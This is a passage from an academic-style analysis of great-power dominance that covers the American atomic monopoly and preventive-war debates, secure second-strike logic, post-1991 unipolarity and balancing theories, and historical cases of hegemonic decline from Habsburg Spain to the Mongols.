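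The Soviet Union began the Berlin blockade in June 1948, cutting the land and water routes to West Berlin after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their parts of Germany. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and newspapers treated them as an atomic threat, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. He refused to give the military custody of atomic bombs, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. American and British aircraft supplied the city in about 275,000 flights, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

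American atomic bombs did not deter the Soviet blockade of Berlin, though they may have helped to deter Soviet forces from shooting at the transport planes. Even that effect is uncertain, because intelligence analysts often doubted that Stalin wanted war (Moody 1995, *Building a Strategic Air Force*), and if they were right, there was less for the bombs to deter.

### The arguments for attacking first

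Advocates of preventive war argued that the monopoly would not last. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, any war would be far worse, so they thought it better to fight, or at least threaten to fight, while only the United States had them.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued from 1945 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and go to war if it refused. He thought it would probably give in. But in a letter of May 1948 he predicted that a war would ruin western Europe and added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. His defenders point out that he was proposing an ultimatum, not a surprise attack. That is true of most of what he wrote, but an ultimatum still risked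 war because the Soviet Union might have rejected it.

Some more influential people held similar views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see its cities razed. Such talk continued after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet Union's bomb sites in a week.

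Truman's government never adopted the idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union. It had too few bombs to expect to disarm such a large country, and poor information about where Soviet factories were. The B-29s needed foreign bases, above all in Britain. The Soviet army would probably have responded to an attack by marching west, so America's allies would have suffered most in a war they had not chosen. Even after a victory, someone would have had to govern about 175 million people, and the whole US Army had only 990,000 soldiers in mid-1947.

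Truman also disliked the atomic bomb. In July 1948 he told David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that it was not a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In May he had asked for a war plan that did not use it, though the secretary of defense later told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request.

The United States also seemed to have time. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb in 1950 at the earliest, but more probably in 1953. Groves had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years.

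NSC 68, a major strategy review completed in April 1950, rejected preventive war on practical and moral grounds. It argued that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop it from dominating most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

### How the monopoly ended

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Beria headed the NKVD, which ran the police and the labour camps. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the scientific work and already had a good deal of information from the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, had passed on secrets too.

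Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years. Espionage could not supply the plutonium, and producing it took most of the effort. Workers, many of them prisoners, mined uranium in Central Asia and eastern Europe and built reactors and a chemical plant in the Urals. The first production reactor started in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in Kazakhstan, ending the American monopoly. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific a few days later, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

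### Unable or unwilling?

The government was partly responsible for the small size of the stockpile, so the shortage does not by itself show that the United States could not have turned its monopoly into dominance. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States built seven weapons in 1946 and four in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Production was slow at first partly because the reactors had problems and many scientists had gone home, and partly because there was little urgency. Moody dates the decision to build a strong atomic strike force to the end of 1947.

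The bombers are even clearer evidence that Truman was not determined to exploit the monopoly. The air force had nearly 3,000 B-29s when Japan surrendered. Modifying one to carry the bomb cost $32,500, so modifying a hundred more would have cost about $3.25 million. Truman could surely have found the money and cleared more mechanics to do the work.

Very few people at the time knew the size of the nuclear stockpile, and the planners who wanted 196 bombs in 1946 assumed that there were plenty. Truman received no proper briefing on the stockpile until September 1946, so his restraint during the first year probably had little to do with knowing how weak the arsenal was.

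The years after 1949 offer a better test of whether weakness alone kept the United States from preventive war. If it did, such a war should have become more likely as the American arsenal grew. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, and LeMay had turned Strategic Air Command into an effective force. The Soviet Union had perhaps 120 weapons and few ways of delivering them to American cities. President Eisenhower's government discussed preventive war and ruled it out in 1954. The test is imperfect because Soviet bombs could by then have destroyed London and Paris. Still, the decision is hard to explain without some unwillingness to start such a war.

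Inability still explains much of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The best evidence comes from Harmon and colleagues, who assumed that the bombs could be delivered without any problems and still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The United States could probably have had more bombs and bombers by 1948, but it would also have needed an army large enough to defend western Europe and then occupy the Soviet Union. It had just sent such an army home under heavy public pressure. I think the United States could not have won a war quickly or easily in 1948, and probably would not have started one even if it could have.

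The effect of an ultimatum is harder to judge because the United States never sent one. It might have won some concessions, but Fuchs had also told the Soviet Union how fast the Americans were producing bomb material, so Stalin had some basis for suspecting a bluff. In the terms used earlier, American atomic power was unmatched, but not irresistible or unresisted.

### Secure second strike

The United States was still far ahead after the Soviet test. In 1950 it had 299 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about five, which a surprise attack might have destroyed on the ground. A weaker state is much safer once it has a *secure second strike*, nuclear forces that could survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) stressed how difficult this was. The weapons had to survive, someone had to be able to order their use, and they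 had to get past the enemy's defences. States have since tried to protect their missiles by putting them in submarines, on trucks and in concrete silos.

Destroying a large missile force completely is very hard. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one with a single warhead. On average, ten missiles survive. If the attacker fires two warheads at each missile, and the warheads fail independently, the chance of destroying each missile rises to 99 per cent. But the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one will probably survive.

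In practice, failures are correlated. Destroying the command system might prevent every launch, while losing track of a single submarine might leave a dozen or more missiles untouched. An attacker would have to be very confident about all of this before risking its own cities.

A state with a secure second strike can therefore avoid conquest without matching its enemy's arsenal or being able to win a war. It only has to threaten more damage than the conquest is worth to the enemy, and very few conquests are worth losing several large cities.

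One objection is that retaliation would come too late to save the victim and might bring on further attacks, so a rational leader might not order it. Thomas Schelling's work on deterrence suggests in reply that an attacker cannot rely on such calm calculation in the middle of a nuclear war. I find this convincing when a state faces destruction, but less so when it stands to lose something minor. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, correctly assuming that Britain would not use its nuclear weapons.

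### Lieber and Press on a disarming strike

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Russia had lost most of its Soviet-era missile submarines and rarely sent the rest to sea. Its mobile missiles spent most of their time in garrison, and its early-warning system had gaps. American submarine-launched missiles had become accurate enough to destroy missile silos.

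Lieber and Press modelled a US attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime readiness and found that probably none would survive. They argued that the United States was gaining an advantage that most analysts thought impossible, and that China's much smaller force was even more vulnerable, but they did not predict that the United States would attack.

Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, replied that the United States was not seeking such a capability. Other critics doubted that any president would trust a model that far, since even one mistake could lead to the loss of an American city. Bruce Blair and Chen Yali made a similar argument in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006). The model's result also depends on surprise, which would be hard to achieve in a crisis, when an attack is most likely. Russia could send its submarines to sea, disperse its mobile missiles, or launch as soon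 as it detected incoming warheads.

These are good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike was ever a usable option, but they do not show that second-strike forces are always secure. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green found in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War much better than outsiders realised. Since 2006 Russia has built new submarines and mobile missiles, and China has expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads. Better sensors, perhaps aided by AI, could make these forces easier to find.

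If the United States did come close to nuclear primacy in the 2000s, it gained little obvious influence from it. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, two years after Lieber and Press published their argument, and the United States did not threaten to use nuclear weapons.

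## The United States after 1991

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States without a rival of comparable strength. By 2000 no great power had formed a military alliance against the United States, and scholars were arguing about why. Europe's record since 1495 suggested that the next strongest states would sooner or later combine against it, and the obvious candidates were Russia, China, Japan, Germany and France. But Russia let its army decay, Germany and Japan stayed in their American alliances, and most of the countries that had just escaped Soviet control asked to join NATO, which the United States leads.

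### The forecasts

The columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990), in *The Unipolar Moment*, was one of the first to call the post-Cold War world unipolar. He thought it premature to expect power to spread to Japan, Germany and others, as most commentators did, because both countries had kept a low profile when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a large economy alone did not make a great power. He expected equals of the United States to appear in "perhaps another generation or so". He suggested that unipolarity would last three or four decades, or only one if Americans ruined their own economy.

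Academic realists expected unipolarity to end sooner. Christopher Layne argued in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that the world would become multipolar between 2000 and 2010. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz listed the likely new great powers as China, Japan, either the European Union or a German-led coalition, and eventually Russia. He thought that China would become one "even without trying very hard" and that Japan would in time build nuclear weapons. He gave no date because he thought the theory could predict that a new balance would form, but not when.

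Krauthammer's timing has held up best. A generation after 1990 is roughly 2015 to 2020, when many scholars began to treat China as a great power. Waltz was right about China, but Japan still has no nuclear weapons and Europe has no common army. Waltz also declined to give a date, which made his forecast almost impossible to refute and of little use to a government planning its defences in 1995.

Layne admitted in 2006 that he and Waltz had been wrong about the speed of the change, and explained that the states best placed to balance had all had troubles at home. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) point out in *American Primacy in Perspective* that Russia's decline sped up in the 1990s and Japan's economy stagnated. Layne added that these states had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it, and that balancing against a state that already dominates is harder than balancing against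 one still rising. The United States already had its bases and allies in 1991, whereas Louis XIV's enemies could try to stop his next conquest.

### The gap and the ocean

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. He thought no coalition had formed against the United States because the American lead was too large for opposition to be worthwhile, and because the states that might have opposed it were close to one another, while the United States was an ocean away.

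The size of the American lead matters because one state has to be the first to oppose the United States. In Layne's summary of this view, no state was strong enough to act as a "coalition magnet" that could attract partners and protect them from American punishment while the alliance formed. The first state to arm openly would have faced American hostility at once and might never have received help.

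Geography made it even harder for any state to start balancing against the United States. If Germany had doubled its army in 1995 to check American power, France and Poland would have been alarmed long before Washington was, and would probably have asked Washington for help. Waltz, who disagreed with Wohlforth about how long unipolarity would last, quotes a European diplomat who made the same point: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

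One objection is that the United States was not really an ocean away, since in 2000 it had about 100,000 troops each in Europe and East Asia. Layne argues that when one state has so much power, others have to judge it by what it can do rather than by its location or stated intentions.

The Philippines is a useful test of Wohlforth's argument about geography because it sent American forces away and later let them return. Its senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991, and the last American forces left the following year. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which both countries claim. It signed an agreement on visiting American forces in 1998, and in 2014 it let them use Philippine bases again. The Philippines had felt free to expel the distant United States until China, which is nearby, worried it. This supports Wohlforth's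 argument, but the case of one fairly small country cannot show how Russia or China would behave.

### Institutions and nuclear weapons

John Ikenberry argues that no coalition formed against the United States because it restrained itself through institutions that gave other states a say, which left them with less to fear. Layne quotes his description of American hegemony as "reluctant, open, and highly institutionalized". Waltz thought this confused cause and effect. In his view, strong states create institutions, use them as they like and break their rules when it suits them. He thought NATO survived the Cold War mainly because the United States wanted it to.

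The two wars against Iraq allow a rough comparison. In 1991 the United States had the approval of the UN Security Council, and its partners paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003 it invaded without such approval and paid nearly the whole bill itself. As Ikenberry would expect, ignoring the institution had a financial cost. But no ally left NATO. *Book review* (Stuenkel, 2015) discusses a 2008 book by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who argued that the damage to America's reputation had few tangible effects, for example on other countries' economic policies towards it.

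Ikenberry's explanation also covers only some of the states that might have opposed the United States. Germany, Japan and France belonged to American-led institutions and could influence their decisions. Russia and China mostly did not, so institutional restraint can hardly be the main reason why they held back in the 1990s.

Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) argues that states balance against a stronger power in order to survive, and that a secure nuclear second strike already protects their survival. Unipolarity can therefore last a long time, but only if the leading state also lets the economies of other nuclear powers grow. If it tries to hold back their growth, nuclear weapons protect them from invasion but not from slow decline, and they have a reason to build forces that can compete with its own.

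Monteiro's explanation fits China before about 2010. China kept a small nuclear arsenal and spent a modest share of its income on its military, while the United States bought its exports and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The explanation does not fit Germany or Japan, which have no nuclear weapons. Monteiro classes Japan as a minor power, but Japan was safe because the United States protected it, which is closer to Ikenberry's or Wohlforth's explanation. There was probably no single reason why no coalition formed against the United States, since different states had different reasons for not joining one.

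### Soft balancing over Iraq

Some scholars thought that balancing had begun in a milder form. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia worked together to deny the United States a UN resolution authorising war against Iraq. Robert Pape, in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), called such measures "soft balancing". They did not directly challenge American military superiority but used institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American plans. He warned that they could prepare the way for arms buildups and opposing alliances if the Bush administration kept using force aggressively and unilaterally.

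Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, found the same behaviour over both Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq. In his account, the second-tier powers did not fear for their own existence, so they formed temporary coalitions and bargained within the United Nations instead of arming against the United States.

According to Layne, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argued that the other major powers had the means to balance against the United States but no reason to, because it was hostile only to terrorists and a few "rogue" states. They regarded the quarrel over Iraq as ordinary diplomatic friction. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), Brooks and Wohlforth complained that scholars who saw soft balancing in other states' behaviour had not considered alternative explanations for it. They tested four: economic interest, regional security, honest disagreement about policy, and domestic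 politics.

Germany's conduct supports the critics. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder campaigned against the Iraq war in 2002 and narrowly won re-election, so he had a domestic reason to oppose it. But his government let American aircraft use German bases and airspace throughout the invasion. A government that wanted to limit American power, and not just to stay out of an unpopular war, could have started by denying the aircraft that access. France moved closer to the United States afterwards and rejoined NATO's military command in 2009. Pape could answer that his warning was conditional, and that the Bush administration started no further wars of this kind.

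Layne suggested another category, "leash-slipping", for allies that build up their forces to act independently rather than because they fear an American attack. The European Union's 1999 plan for a rapid-reaction force of 60,000 troops is an example, though the EU never deployed such a force.

### Command of the commons

Barry Posen's *Command of the Commons* (2003) defines more precisely where American forces were dominant. His commons are the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. A state commands them if it gets far more military use out of them than anyone else, can deny them to others, and would win a fight over them. American military reach depended on this command.

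By Monteiro's count, eighteen countries had ocean-going war fleets, and the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen combined. The F-15 fighter had 107 victories and no defeats in air combat. No enemy aircraft had killed an American soldier since April 1953. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition drove it out of Kuwait with 148 American combat deaths.

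American forces lost much of this advantage near the ground or close to shore, in what Posen called the "contested zones". Guns and portable missiles can hit low-flying aircraft. Mines, small boats and land-based missiles can threaten ships near a coast. In cities, local fighters know the streets and can hide among civilians. In October 1993 Somali militiamen in Mogadishu shot down two American helicopters and killed eighteen soldiers, and the United States withdrew from Somalia within six months.

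Cheaper weapons have since made these zones more dangerous. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone. From late 2023 the Houthis, who control part of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea, and most of the large container lines sent their vessels around Africa instead, despite American and British air strikes. The Houthis could not have challenged the US Navy in the open ocean, but they could drive much of the shipping away from this route because it runs through a strait about 20 miles wide beside their own coast.

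Ikenberry and colleagues accepted in 2009 that other powers could challenge American forces near their homelands. A large state can extend this contested zone much farther from shore. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China then spent years building missiles that could sink such ships at long range, so the same response would now be much riskier.

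### Thirteen years of war

Wohlforth expected unipolarity to be peaceful because no other state could hope to win a contest with the United States. Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one of them. But he points out that the United States was at war in thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, and he compares this period with earlier ones.

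| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for all great powers, added together | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The difference between unipolarity and earlier periods is real but smaller than it looks. Eleven of the thirteen years in which the United States was at war come from Afghanistan, where fighting began in 2001 and was still going on when the data end. Counting only the years in which the United States fought another country's government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003) lowers the share to 18 per cent, the same as under multipolarity. The averages for the earlier periods also include great powers that fought less than the United States, which was at war in Korea and Vietnam for about thirteen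 of the 44 years of bipolarity, or 30 per cent. The more reliable finding is that the United States entered new wars more often under unipolarity, with four in 22 years compared with two in the 44 years of bipolarity.

In Monteiro's explanation, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower during the Cold War could look to the other for protection, and the danger of a clash between the two made both more careful. Under unipolarity such a state has no other patron. Most small states therefore give way, but some are too hostile to the leading power or its regional friends to do so. These "recalcitrant minor powers" have to protect themselves, ideally with nuclear weapons. The leading power wants to stop them before they succeed, because afterwards it can no longer coerce them. The minor powers may fight even though they would probably lose, because giving in would certainly mean losing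 the weapons that might keep them safe. War can therefore follow even if the leading power only wants to preserve the status quo.

Iraq fits this account well. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 2003 the United States invaded partly to stop a weapons programme that turned out not to exist. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told the Americans that it had nuclear weapons. Monteiro also expected the United States to oppose Iran's nuclear programme, by force if necessary, and in June 2025 American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites.

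Other cases fit Monteiro's argument less well. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, but NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government eight years later, which may have taught other governments not to follow its example. Afghanistan is a bigger problem because it accounts for most of the years the United States spent at war. The Taliban government was not building up its strength against the United States, which invaded because al-Qaeda had planned the attacks of September 11 from Afghan territory. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Wohlforth found it hard to connect Monteiro's logic with what the Taliban, al-Qaeda or the White House did in those years. He added that Iraq and Afghanistan soon turned from wars between states into struggles between recognised governments and insurgents. He estimated that those struggles account for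 well over 90 per cent of the costs and casualties of all American wars since 1990.

In Monteiro's theory, the leading power can also avoid such wars by withdrawing completely from other regions, but he expects this to lead to more wars among the states it leaves behind. He acknowledges that the United States has not tried this, so this part of the theory remains untested.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

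The United States overthrew both governments quickly. The Taliban lost Kabul five weeks after the bombing began in October 2001, and Saddam Hussein's government fell in three weeks. Saddam had hoped that France or Russia would prevent the war, or that casualties would make the Americans give up, but neither happened. France, Russia and China opposed the war at the United Nations, but when it became clear that the United States would invade anyway, none of them did much to stop it.

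Controlling the two countries was harder than invading them. Qin had taken over its rivals' bureaucracies in working order, but in May 2003 the American administrator in Baghdad dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of trained men lost their pay, and some of them joined the insurgency. By 2006 Iraq was in a civil war, and in 2007 the United States had to raise its force to about 170,000 troops to reduce the violence.

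The United States also had limited influence over the Iraqi government it had helped create. In 2008 that government insisted on a date for American troops to leave. In 2011 the United States wanted to keep several thousand troops there, but Iraqi leaders would not give them immunity from local courts, and the troops left in December. By then about 4,400 American service members had died in the war, and Iran, which had sheltered many of Iraq's new leaders in exile, had at least as much influence in Baghdad as the United States.

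In Afghanistan the United States and its allies built an army and police force with some 300,000 members on paper. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000 in 2010 and 2011, but the Taliban survived and recovered. In 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left. By then most of the Afghan army had surrendered or gone home.

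The American defeats in Iraq and Afghanistan are better evidence of the limits of American power than Vietnam was, because no great power armed the insurgents on anything like the scale of Soviet and Chinese aid to North Vietnam. The Taliban had an important refuge in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country that the United States could not simply invade. But most of the fighting took place inside Afghanistan, where American forces controlled the air and could win almost any battle.

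The United States chose to leave Afghanistan. It had only about 2,500 troops there in early 2021 and could have kept them in place, but a larger force had already spent nearly two decades trying to build a government that could survive without it. Staying would have postponed that government's collapse, and nothing suggests that another few years would have prevented it. American power was close to irresistible in removing a government but much weaker in establishing a lasting replacement.

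Layne, writing while the war in Iraq was going badly, warned against concluding that American power was an illusion. He argued that a hegemon does not get everything it wants, but gets its way with others far more often than they do with it. Both defeats did great harm to the United States, but they were compatible with unipolarity because they did not create another pole.

### China, Russia and the forecasts

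In 1999 Wohlforth expected that for "many decades" no state would be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power. But China did that, or came close to it, mainly through economic growth. Its economy overtook the American one at purchasing power parity in the mid-2010s. By 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth were calling unipolarity a "totally inadequate" concept for assessing how America's position had changed. They placed China in a class by itself, but still expected the United States to remain the only superpower for a long time. When they returned to arguing that the world was unipolar in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Joshua Shifrinson replied that unipolarity was "an artifact of the past".

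China's arms buildup also allows a partial test of Monteiro's theory. He predicted that a rising power would mount a military challenge if the United States tried to hold back its growth. The United States began to do so with tariffs in 2018, and much more clearly in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The timing of China's nuclear buildup fits this prediction fairly well, since its arsenal had stayed small for decades and most of the growth has come since 2020. But China's military budget had been rising for more than twenty years before the tariffs, and China probably began planning its new missile silos before American satellites detected them. The budget's long rise better fits Wohlforth's explanation that balancing becomes more feasible as the gap in power closes.

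Waltz warned in 2000 that expanding NATO would alienate Russia and push it towards China. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, three weeks after declaring a "no limits" partnership with China. Stuenkel counts the seizure of Crimea as balancing, because Russia was trying to reduce American influence in what it saw as its own sphere. That was probably one motive. But in 2021 President Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a government that believed this might have wanted to control Ukraine even if NATO had never expanded.

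Russia's neighbours responded as Wohlforth's argument about geography implies. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after both had stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. European governments were arming mainly against Russia, but many also doubted that the United States would keep protecting them. That doubt brings their policy closer to Layne's leash-slipping than it was in 1999.

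Recent assessments disagree about how far opposition to the United States has gone. The American intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 described growing cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and called Russia a catalyst for it because of its needs in Ukraine. North Korea had sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia, and Chinese companies supplied parts for Russian weapons. If the international system is unbalanced and bipolar, as Schweller describes it, China would be at the centre of any such group. Beckley doubts that China and Russia control their own regions, which suggests that the group has little prospect of growing.

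So far the evidence favours Beckley on this point. India is the large state whose choice would matter most. When the United States put tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods in August 2025, India's prime minister made his first visit to China in seven years, but India did not become China's ally. The members of the group have also done little to defend each other, apart from North Korea's help for Russia. Russia and Iran signed a partnership treaty in January 2025 that did not oblige either to fight for the other. When American bombers attacked Iran five months later, Russia and China condemned the attack but sent no forces.

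## How dominant powers lost their position

The United States has lost much of its lead since the 1990s, mainly because China grew faster. It has not lost a war to another great power in that time. Earlier dominant powers lost their positions in several other ways, and some broke up from within at a time when no outsider was strong enough to conquer them.

### Gilpin's account

The best-known general explanation is Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), which assumes that a state expands until the added cost of further expansion equals or exceeds the added benefit. The added cost falls at first because the state can use its existing army and tax collectors in the next province. It later rises as soldiers have to march further and fight stronger neighbours.

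Suppose Avel, from the earlier examples, takes districts outside its valley one at a time, and each pays it 10 coins a year.

| District | Added revenue | Added yearly cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Fifth | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Sixth | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Avel does best to stop after the fifth district, when it collects 50 coins and spends 33. But *Equilibrium and Decline* (1981), the fourth chapter of Gilpin's book, argues that this balance does not last, because the cost of holding a position tends to rise faster than the ability to pay for it. If people beyond the frontier learn to make Avel's crossbows and every garrison has to grow by half, the five districts cost 49.5 coins and the surplus falls from 17 coins to half a coin. If Avel is used to spending 12 coins of the surplus on roads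 and public games, it is now 11.5 coins short every year. Giving up the fifth district, which brings in 10 coins and now costs 13.5, would reduce the shortfall to 8 coins, but the retreat might encourage the other districts to rebel.

Gilpin gives several reasons why a dominant state's costs rise faster than its income. The best weapons become more expensive, economic growth slows, and citizens come to expect more. Allies have little reason to pay their share of a defence that the leading state will provide anyway. Techniques also spread to rivals, who can adopt the latest ones without paying to invent them. Gilpin thinks a dominant state can slow this process but not stop it. New industries may also start elsewhere.

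The government then has to divide a shrinking surplus among defence, consumption and investment. Gilpin's example is the seventeenth-century Netherlands, which raised land taxes to pay for its fleets and armies. Food became more expensive, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became harder to sell abroad.

The main weakness of this account is that nobody can measure the costs and benefits of adding one more province, so a historian can claim that any state that stopped expanding had reached the point where the two balanced. Gilpin admits that his claims are generalisations from history and not tested hypotheses. He also allows that societies can recover. Imperial China, for example, found new resources by settling its southern frontier.

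### Overstretch and power transition

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* argues that military power depends on a productive economy over the long run. A state that takes on more commitments than its economy can support has to move money from investment to defence, which slows its growth and makes the commitments even harder to meet. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch" and warned in 1987 that the United States was at risk of it.

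The main objection is that overstretch is much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. The Soviet Union collapsed four years after Kennedy's book came out. American military spending fell from about 6 per cent of GDP in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent by 2000, and the economy grew quickly. Kennedy had also written at length about Soviet weaknesses, so the book was less wrong than it may seem. Relative decline can also happen without heavy military spending. Britain lost its industrial lead while spending only 2 or 3 per cent of its income on its forces.

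Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in *World Politics* (1958), concerns the moment when another state catches up with the dominant one. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey of such theories, quotes his description of "one country at the apex of the pyramid" of world politics. Countries industrialise at different times, so a large country that starts late can overtake the leader. Organski thought war most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order becomes as powerful as the state that runs it. Balance-of-power theory implies nearly the opposite, that equality makes states safer.

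The weak point of power transition theory is its reliance on whether the challenger is satisfied with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain without a war, and defenders of the theory explain that it was satisfied with the British order. Unless researchers measure satisfaction before they know the outcome, the theory can explain either war or peace. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that major wars between the leading contenders came only when one was overtaking another, but half of these overtakings did not lead to war. Organski also meant the theory for the industrial age, so it is little help with older empires.

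### Four different endings

Habsburg Spain, the Mongols, Qin and the western Roman Empire lost their dominant positions for different reasons. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause contributed.

| | Defeat by a rival | Internal division | Financial exhaustion | Spread of military technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Large, by the Dutch and French | Large by 1640 | Large | Small, since its rivals already had similar weapons |
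| Mongol Empire | Small | Decisive | Small | Small |
| Qin | None from outside | Decisive | Unclear | Small |
| Western Rome | Large, by several groups | Large | Large after 439 | Moderate |

Philip II ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, along with much of Italy, the Netherlands and Spanish America. He had silver from Mexico and Peru, but he fought the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, Dutch rebels from 1568, England from 1585 and France in the 1590s. He stopped paying his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. In 1576 his unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, which drove provinces that had stayed loyal to join the rebels.

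Spain raised much more money to meet these costs. Gilpin quotes the historian Carlo Cipolla's finding that revenue from two major taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596, though prices more than tripled, so the real increase was much smaller. According to Kennedy, interest took about two-thirds of royal revenue by the time Philip died. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth argue in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014) that Philip was short of cash rather than insolvent when he defaulted, and that his bankers settled with him and went on lending.

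Philip II's successors kept fighting and defaulted several more times. Spain was already at war with France and the Dutch when Catalonia and Portugal rebelled in 1640. It recognised Dutch independence in 1648, gave up land to France in 1659 and accepted the loss of Portugal in 1668. Spain's own policy had also strengthened the Dutch. In George Modelski's account, which *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* summarises, Philip banned trade with the Dutch rebels after acquiring Portugal, so they sailed to Asia themselves and took over the Portuguese spice trade.

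Spain is probably the best case for Kennedy's argument, but it lost its primacy in Europe well before it lost most of its empire. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimates that the empire covered 7.1 million square kilometres in 1640 and 13.7 million in 1780. Spain lost most of this territory only when its American colonies broke away after Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808.

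The Mongols divided while they were still winning wars. Genghis Khan's family had no fixed rule of succession. An assembly of princes and commanders chose the Great Khan from among Genghis's descendants, and each branch of the family had its own lands and troops. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, rival assemblies chose his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke to succeed him, and the two fought each other for four years. A third brother, Hülegü, was conquering Syria when Möngke died and withdrew most of his army. In September 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt destroyed the force he had left behind. Hülegü was soon at war with his cousin Berke, who ruled the Mongols of the western steppe and sided with the Mamluks.

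The Mamluks kept the Mongols out of Egypt but could not threaten Mongolia or China, and Kublai went on to conquer all of southern China by 1279. Gilpin mentions that an empire can break up when one group pursues its own gains at the expense of the whole, but he treats conquest by outsiders as the more usual ending. The Mongol case fits the first pattern. It is poorly explained as a state weighing its costs and benefits, because the princes weighed costs and benefits for themselves rather than for the empire.

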